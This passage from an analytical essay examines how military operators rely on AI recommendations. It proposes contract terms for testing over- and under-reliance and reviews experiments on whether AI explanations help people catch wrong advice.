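The Pentagon now has fewer people to work out how to test these tools. Hegseth gave the operational testing office only seven days to make its 2025 staff cuts, War on the Rocks reports. The responsible AI office started developing clearer testing processes in spring 2026, but then lost staff to a buyout programme and a return-to-office order. President Trump's June memorandum called for standard testing methods and a reserve corps of outside experts, but it did not name an office to ensure AI is reliable or direct any money to that task.

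A War on the Rocks commentary arguing for more funding concludes that nobody in the Pentagon can independently evaluate generative AI on the scale required. Individual commands may have capable test teams, but GAO's figures on unfilled posts in the responsible AI division are consistent with that conclusion. For now, a buyer who wants to know how operators will perform with a tool may have to write the test into the contract.

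### A test that a buyer could require

For a tool that recommends targets, the contract might set out the following terms. The numbers are illustrative.

1. The buyer and vendor agree on the time limit and pass marks before anyone sees results.
2. Government testers choose the cases, grade the answers and own the data.
3. Twenty-four of the intended operators take part, not the vendor's staff. Each handles 40 cases without AI, 40 with the AI and its ordinary display, and 40 with the AI and the new explanation tool. The sets are equally hard, and different operators work through them in different orders.
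4. In each set with AI, 12 outputs are wrong, four each because of stale data, a lost feed and a confident error. They are errors that operators usually catch when working alone.
5. Testers record every decision and how long it took, stop each session twice to ask what is going on, and collect all six workload ratings at the end.
6. Each crew also stands a four-hour watch with only two faults, because people who meet an error every few minutes stay more alert than they would in normal service.

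This gives 288 decisions on wrong outputs for each display. If the decisions were independent, chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than about 8 percentage points between the displays. In practice, chance can produce a somewhat larger gap, because one careless operator can make many of the errors.

| Measure | Pass mark |
|---|---|
| Over-reliance | Operators accept no more than 25% of wrong outputs |
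| Under-reliance | Operators reject no more than 10% of right outputs |
| Harm from bad advice | When the AI is wrong, operators do no more than 5 percentage points worse than without it |
| Time | Operators make 95% of decisions within the limit |
| Awareness | When asked, 90% of operators know which feeds are down |

Tools A and B would both fail on over-reliance, and tool B would also fail on under-reliance. At 90 seconds a case, the 120 cases take each operator three hours, or 72 operator-hours in all, before the long watch. A unit can't repeat that every time a vendor updates its model, but it could test eight operators for an hour each on new cases. The testers should keep those cases secret so the vendor can't tune the model to pass.

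## Do explanations help operators decide better?

Explanations sometimes help people reject bad advice from an AI, but they can also make bad advice more persuasive. The difference seems to depend largely on whether the explanation helps people check the AI's answer. People benefited most when an explanation made checking that answer quicker than working out their own.

There is less evidence than the volume of research suggests. Ashley Suh and colleagues at MIT Lincoln Laboratory searched about 18,000 papers on explainable AI and found that fewer than 1 percent had tested explanations on people. Military experiments are even rarer. A 2017 review for Australia's defence ministry, Bhaskara's *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact*, found only five studies that compared different amounts of explanation from an autonomous system.

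### Operators directing several vehicles

The most encouraging of these is Mercado, Chen and colleagues' *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (2016). Participants directed a mixed group of unmanned vehicles on simulated missions. For each mission, a software agent recommended one plan and offered an alternative. Its recommendation was wrong in three of every eight missions because of outside information, such as the commander's intent or an intelligence report.

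Every participant used three displays. The plainest showed only the plans. Another added the agent's reasoning, in text and in a diagram of how factors such as speed and sensor coverage affected its choice. The fullest also showed what the agent was unsure about, for example how fog would affect a vehicle's speed. Bhaskara gives the results, from which the first row here follows by subtraction:

| Display | Right recommendations accepted | Wrong recommendations rejected |
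|---|---|---|
| Plans only | 76% | 55% |
| Plans and reasoning | 87% | 67% |
| Plans, reasoning and uncertainty | 89% | 81% |

Accepting every recommendation would have been right in 62.5 percent of missions. Participants were right in about 68, 80 and 86 percent with the three displays. With the notes on uncertainty, they rejected many more wrong plans without rejecting more right ones, so the notes did more than make them suspicious. Their scores on d′, which measures how well people tell right outputs from wrong ones, were roughly 0.8, 1.6 and 2.1. Participants did not take longer or report a higher workload with the fuller displays.

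The study's conditions favoured the explanations in two ways. The researchers designed both the agent and its explanations, so the stated reasons matched the agent's recommendations, whereas a language model's stated reasons may not reflect how it reached its answer. The agent was also wrong three times in eight, which is often enough to keep people wary of its recommendations.

Adding information to an explanation can also undo its benefit. In *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017), a US Army study, participants supervised a three-vehicle convoy, and an agent sometimes suggested changing route. When the agent gave a reason, such as dense fog ahead, participants accepted fewer wrong suggestions than when it gave none. When it also stated how long ago the fog report had arrived, they accepted more wrong suggestions than with the reason alone, and did not do significantly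 better than people who had seen no reason.

That result casts doubt on the idea that operators should see how old the evidence is. A likely explanation is that participants couldn't use the age. An hour-old report of fog doesn't show whether the fog has lifted, and they had no information about the alternative route to compare it with. When Wright and colleagues gave participants information about both routes in a second experiment, the agent's reasons had little effect, and differences between individuals mattered more. Showing the age may therefore help only if there is also a limit on how old the evidence can be or a quick way to get a new report.

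The other studies in Bhaskara's review also had mixed results. In one, showing reasoning and predicted outcomes improved people's awareness of the situation, but not when the display also showed uncertainty. In another, people accepted good advice most often when the display showed uncertainty, but they rated that display as less usable. The results may differ partly because "high transparency" meant showing predicted outcomes in some experiments and showing uncertainty or the age of a report in others.

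### What DARPA's programme found

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, began a four-year programme on explainable AI in 2017 to help end users understand, trust and effectively manage AI systems (*DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program*, Gunning, Vorm and colleagues, 2021). Its research teams tested their methods on about 12,700 people, 10,800 of them without supervision, for example through Amazon's online marketplace for small tasks.

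Turek's presentation *Explainable AI (XAI)* lists the programme's main lessons. Users preferred systems that explained their decisions. Explanations improved people's performance only if the task was hard enough that people needed help. Explanations were more useful when the AI was wrong, especially in unusual cases, but the mental effort of interpreting them could make people perform worse. The presentation gives no effect sizes for these lessons and cites an evaluation from May 2019, so they may mostly reflect the programme's first half.

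Understanding an AI is different from making a good decision, as one of the programme's experiments shows. Researchers gave radiologists example X-rays to explain how an algorithm diagnosed a collapsed lung. The radiologists were then better at predicting the algorithm's conclusion than at telling whether the patient had the condition.

### Persuasion without better judgment

In a well-known civilian study from 2021, Gagan Bansal and colleagues had people judge the tone of product reviews and answer law-school admission questions. An AI about as accurate as the participants gave them advice, in some conditions with an explanation. The advice made people more accurate, but adding explanations did not improve their accuracy further. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong.

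Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments also found that explanations made no significant difference to how well people and AI performed together. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI. These losses were concentrated in tasks where people made decisions rather than created something. Explanations may have helped in some experiments and done harm in others, so the lack of an average effect doesn't prove that they are useless, but a buyer has no reason to assume that adding them will help.

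Heat maps did little for professionals either. In 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues asked 457 hospital clinicians to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure from written cases and chest X-rays. Without AI, they were right 73 percent of the time. A sound AI model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, or 4.4 with heat maps. A deliberately biased model lowered it by 11.3 points. With heat maps, accuracy still fell by 9.1 points, even though the maps highlighted irrelevant parts of the X-ray, which should have exposed the bias. The difference between the two falls was small enough to be due to chance.

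Language models write fluent explanations for wrong answers as well as right ones. Sunnie Kim and colleagues (2025) had 308 people answer questions with help from a language model. Explanations made them rely more on the model's answers, whether right or wrong. They relied less on wrong answers when the model supplied sources or when its explanation contained contradictions. In a 2024 study by Chenglei Si and colleagues, people checked factual claims faster with a language model's explanations than with retrieved passages, and about as accurately overall, but they relied too much on explanations that were wrong. Mark Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers even when the answers were no more accurate.

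Newer models make fewer mistakes than those in these experiments. That should reduce the number of bad answers people accept, but it doesn't make the remaining errors easier to spot. A staff officer reading a well-written half-page on why the enemy will use the northern bridge should not take its length or polish as evidence that the prediction is right.

### When an explanation makes checking cheaper

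In 2023, Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues directly tested how effort affects over-reliance on AI. In five experiments, 731 people had to find the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. In easy mazes, explanations made no difference to over-reliance, since people could find the way out themselves. In hard mazes, a highlighted route reduced over-reliance, because following a line is much easier than searching a maze. People also over-relied on the AI when the explanation was harder to use, and did so less when they could earn more money for a right answer.

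These results suggest that people weigh, perhaps without noticing, whether checking is worth the trouble. In simplified form, a check is worthwhile if:

*p* × *c* × *H* > *k*

Here *p* is the chance that the AI is wrong, *c* the chance that a check would reveal the error, *H* the harm this would prevent, and *k* the time and effort of checking. A highlighted route raises *c* and lowers *k*. A larger reward raises *H*. The uncertainty notes in the vehicle experiment probably made *p* seem higher in the missions where something was missing. A fluent rationale that nobody can check makes *p* seem lower without changing *k*, so people check less even though the AI is wrong just as often.

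Time makes the difference larger. Suppose an analyst has an hour to review 40 recommendations, eight of them wrong, and needs six minutes to work out one case from scratch. A full review always finds an error, and a quick check finds nine in ten. If the analyst picks cases at random, the average results are:

| What the display adds | Time per case | Cases reviewed | Errors found, of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
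| Nothing | 6 minutes | 10 | 2 |
| A rationale that takes 30 seconds to read and can't be checked | 6.5 minutes | 9 | 1.8 |
| A recent image that confirms or refutes the claim | 1 minute | 40 | 7.2 |

The analyst would find more errors with the quick check than by reviewing ten cases thoroughly, even if the quick check caught only a third of errors. The rationale that the analyst can't check does slightly worse than no explanation, and it would do worse still if it persuaded the analyst to skip the review.

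In a review of earlier experiments, Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld similarly argued that explanations improve decisions only so far as they help people verify the AI's answer. This fits the civilian results well, since people still have to read a product review when words in it are highlighted, but can use a source to look up a fact. It also explains why DARPA's teams saw benefits only on difficult tasks. But most of these studies weren't designed to measure the effort of checking, so this is an after-the-fact interpretation of their results. The direct test used mazes, where a wrong route is much easier to recognise than a wrong target.

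Operators cannot quickly check the answers to some military questions. If software forecasts that a brigade will cross a river on Thursday, no explanation can let the operator verify the forecast on Tuesday. The operator can still check the facts behind it, such as whether bridging equipment has arrived, and look up how often similar forecasts came true. Beyond that, an explanation can do little more than persuade the operator that the forecast is right.

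Another approach is to make people think before they see the AI's answer. In 2021, Zana Buçinca and colleagues had 199 people choose healthier ingredients for meals with help from an AI. Some had to decide first, some had to wait for the AI's suggestion, and some saw it only if they asked. These designs reduced over-reliance more than ordinary explanations did, and they worked better for people who enjoy thinking hard about problems. But people gave the poorest ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most, so a unit that chose its tools by user satisfaction might reject the most effective one. Time is also a constraint. A planner in a headquarters could easily note a preferred route before opening the software's list, but an air defence crew with 20 seconds probably couldn't do the equivalent.

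### Are explanations mainly for engineers?

The philosopher Nathan Wood argued in a 2024 article that the military value of explainable AI to people in the field is easy to overstate, though he does not oppose its use. Many autonomous weapons contain no AI, and most of the rest use AI simple enough to explain without special methods. For the few that are opaque, Wood thinks explainability mainly helps the people who design a system and find its faults. Operators need to work well with the system as a team, which depends more on knowing what it does well and when it fails than on explainability. He also warns that operators may use an explainable system less carefully because it seems less likely to make mistakes.

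Some of DARPA's clearest results support Wood, and they come from tasks that engineers do. Turek describes a technique that used explanations to check whether an image classifier was using the right evidence. It raised accuracy on similar types of aircraft from 87.5 to 88.9 percent without requiring an operator to read anything. Another tool helped people find sabotaged classifiers better than automated methods did alone. Wood's warning about false confidence also matches what Bansal, Kim and their colleagues observed.

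His argument applies less well to command software than to weapons. A headquarters system such as Maven contains neural networks and language models, so few of its outputs are easy to explain. In the vehicle experiment, participants who saw the agent's reasoning rejected more of its wrong plans, which is also evidence against a general claim that explanations make users careless.

Another reply is that operators must accept or reject individual recommendations, which can't be decided from average reliability. Suppose a system is right about 95 percent of buildings in a city. That figure may justify using it there, but an analyst can't tell from it which five buildings in a list of a hundred are wrong. The law requires attackers to verify each target, and the system's accuracy on the other 95 doesn't protect people in those five. An operator may also know something the system may not, such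 as that a family moved in last week. To use that knowledge, the operator must be able to see whether the system has already taken it into account.

Wood could answer that this calls for evidence about the building, not an explanation of the AI. That is often right, and it is a good reason to pay for fresh images before heat maps. But this answer fails when nobody can observe the target directly, or when the analyst doesn't know which fact is in doubt. Participants in the vehicle experiment already had the commander's intent and the intelligence reports. The agent's reasoning still helped them, probably because they could compare the information the agent had used with what they knew.

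The two positions are therefore closer than they first appear. Operators rarely need to know how a neural network turned pixels into a score, and Wood is right that this knowledge mostly helps engineers. But to contest a recommendation, operators need to see which facts it rests on and which are missing. Zhang and colleagues note that most explanation designs are still static, so a user who doubts one fact can't check how the recommendation would change without it.

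### From students and online workers to trained crews

Most participants in these experiments were students or online workers, who knew their mistakes would not kill anyone. The best evidence on whether military personnel behave differently comes from a survey experiment that researchers ran first on the public and later on officer cadets. It measured how readily each group followed bad advice, but it did not test explanations.

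In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), 9,000 adults in nine countries had seven or ten seconds to judge from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly. They then received advice from an AI or a human analyst, which was right or wrong at random, and could change their answer. After advice from the AI, about 25 percent of people with a moderate background in AI changed their answer, compared with 20 percent of those with the least background and 16 percent of those with the most. A short introductory course could therefore make operators trust AI more before further experience makes them more careful.

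However, this measure doesn't distinguish good changes of mind from bad ones. Participants got an average of 2.65 out of five practice aircraft right, when guessing would have given them 2.5. People who can't do the task have good reason to take advice, so the results may not apply to trained aircraft spotters.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age from the original survey who had attended university. When the AI's advice on the easier aircraft was wrong, cadets switched to its answer in an estimated 8.3 percent of cases and civilians in 18.2 percent. These estimates adjust for differences in age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge and opinions of AI. The unadjusted figures of 3.9 and 9.0 percent are lower because they are shares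 of all trials with AI advice, including those in which the AI was right.

Kahn and colleagues think military education may explain the gap between cadets and civilians, but say they can't prove it. The cadets were much better at the task, getting 77 percent right in practice compared with 52 percent for the civilians, and statistical adjustment may not fully remove the effect of that advantage. The cadets also took the survey three years after the civilians, by which time ChatGPT had made AI mistakes familiar to many people.

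The study's finding on under-reliance is weaker. It reports that cadets and civilians rejected right advice equally often, in 44 to 45 percent of trials. But it counts anyone who didn't change their answer as having rejected the advice, and the number of trials suggests that this includes people who had already given the right answer. The cadets' total of 516 trials is close to the 524 one would expect if the researchers had counted every easy round with AI advice:

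236 cadets × 5 easy rounds × 4/9 with AI advice ≈ 524

Someone who already agreed with the AI has not rejected its advice, so the true rate of under-reliance could be far lower.

The cadets' response to information about testing is more useful for designers. They changed their answers in 8.5 percent of cases when the adviser was described as having "undergone extensive testing and training", and in 4.6 percent when it was described as still in testing. For the civilians, the difference was negligible. This suggests that future officers would pay attention to a display of test results. The information couldn't improve their decisions in this experiment, because the adviser described as well tested was right no more often than the other.

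Cadets answering a 12-minute survey for a few bonus points are in a very different situation from a crew under attack. Some of the differences probably help real crews do better. They know the task, they can check some facts at a glance, and their mistakes have far worse consequences for them. Other differences work against them. A real system may be wrong once in 50 cases instead of three times in eight, and an earlier review that Kahn and colleagues cite found that people made more automation bias errors when the automation's accuracy was constant than when it varied. Fatigue and competing tasks make each check harder. A junior operator may also hesitate to contest a recommendation that a commander has already endorsed, a pressure that people working alone at a computer don't face.

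The direction of the main civilian results is therefore more likely to carry over than their size. Trained clinicians were vulnerable to biased advice, and so were the nurses and nursing students in the joint activity tests, so professional training doesn't remove the problem. But a percentage from students solving mazes can't predict how many bad targets a targeting cell would accept.

Training may matter as much as the display. Mohan's *Managing Expectations* (2022), a policy brief from the Indian think tank ORF, argues that an explanation serves no purpose if the user hasn't learned to understand it. This is especially true for a crew with only seconds to decide.
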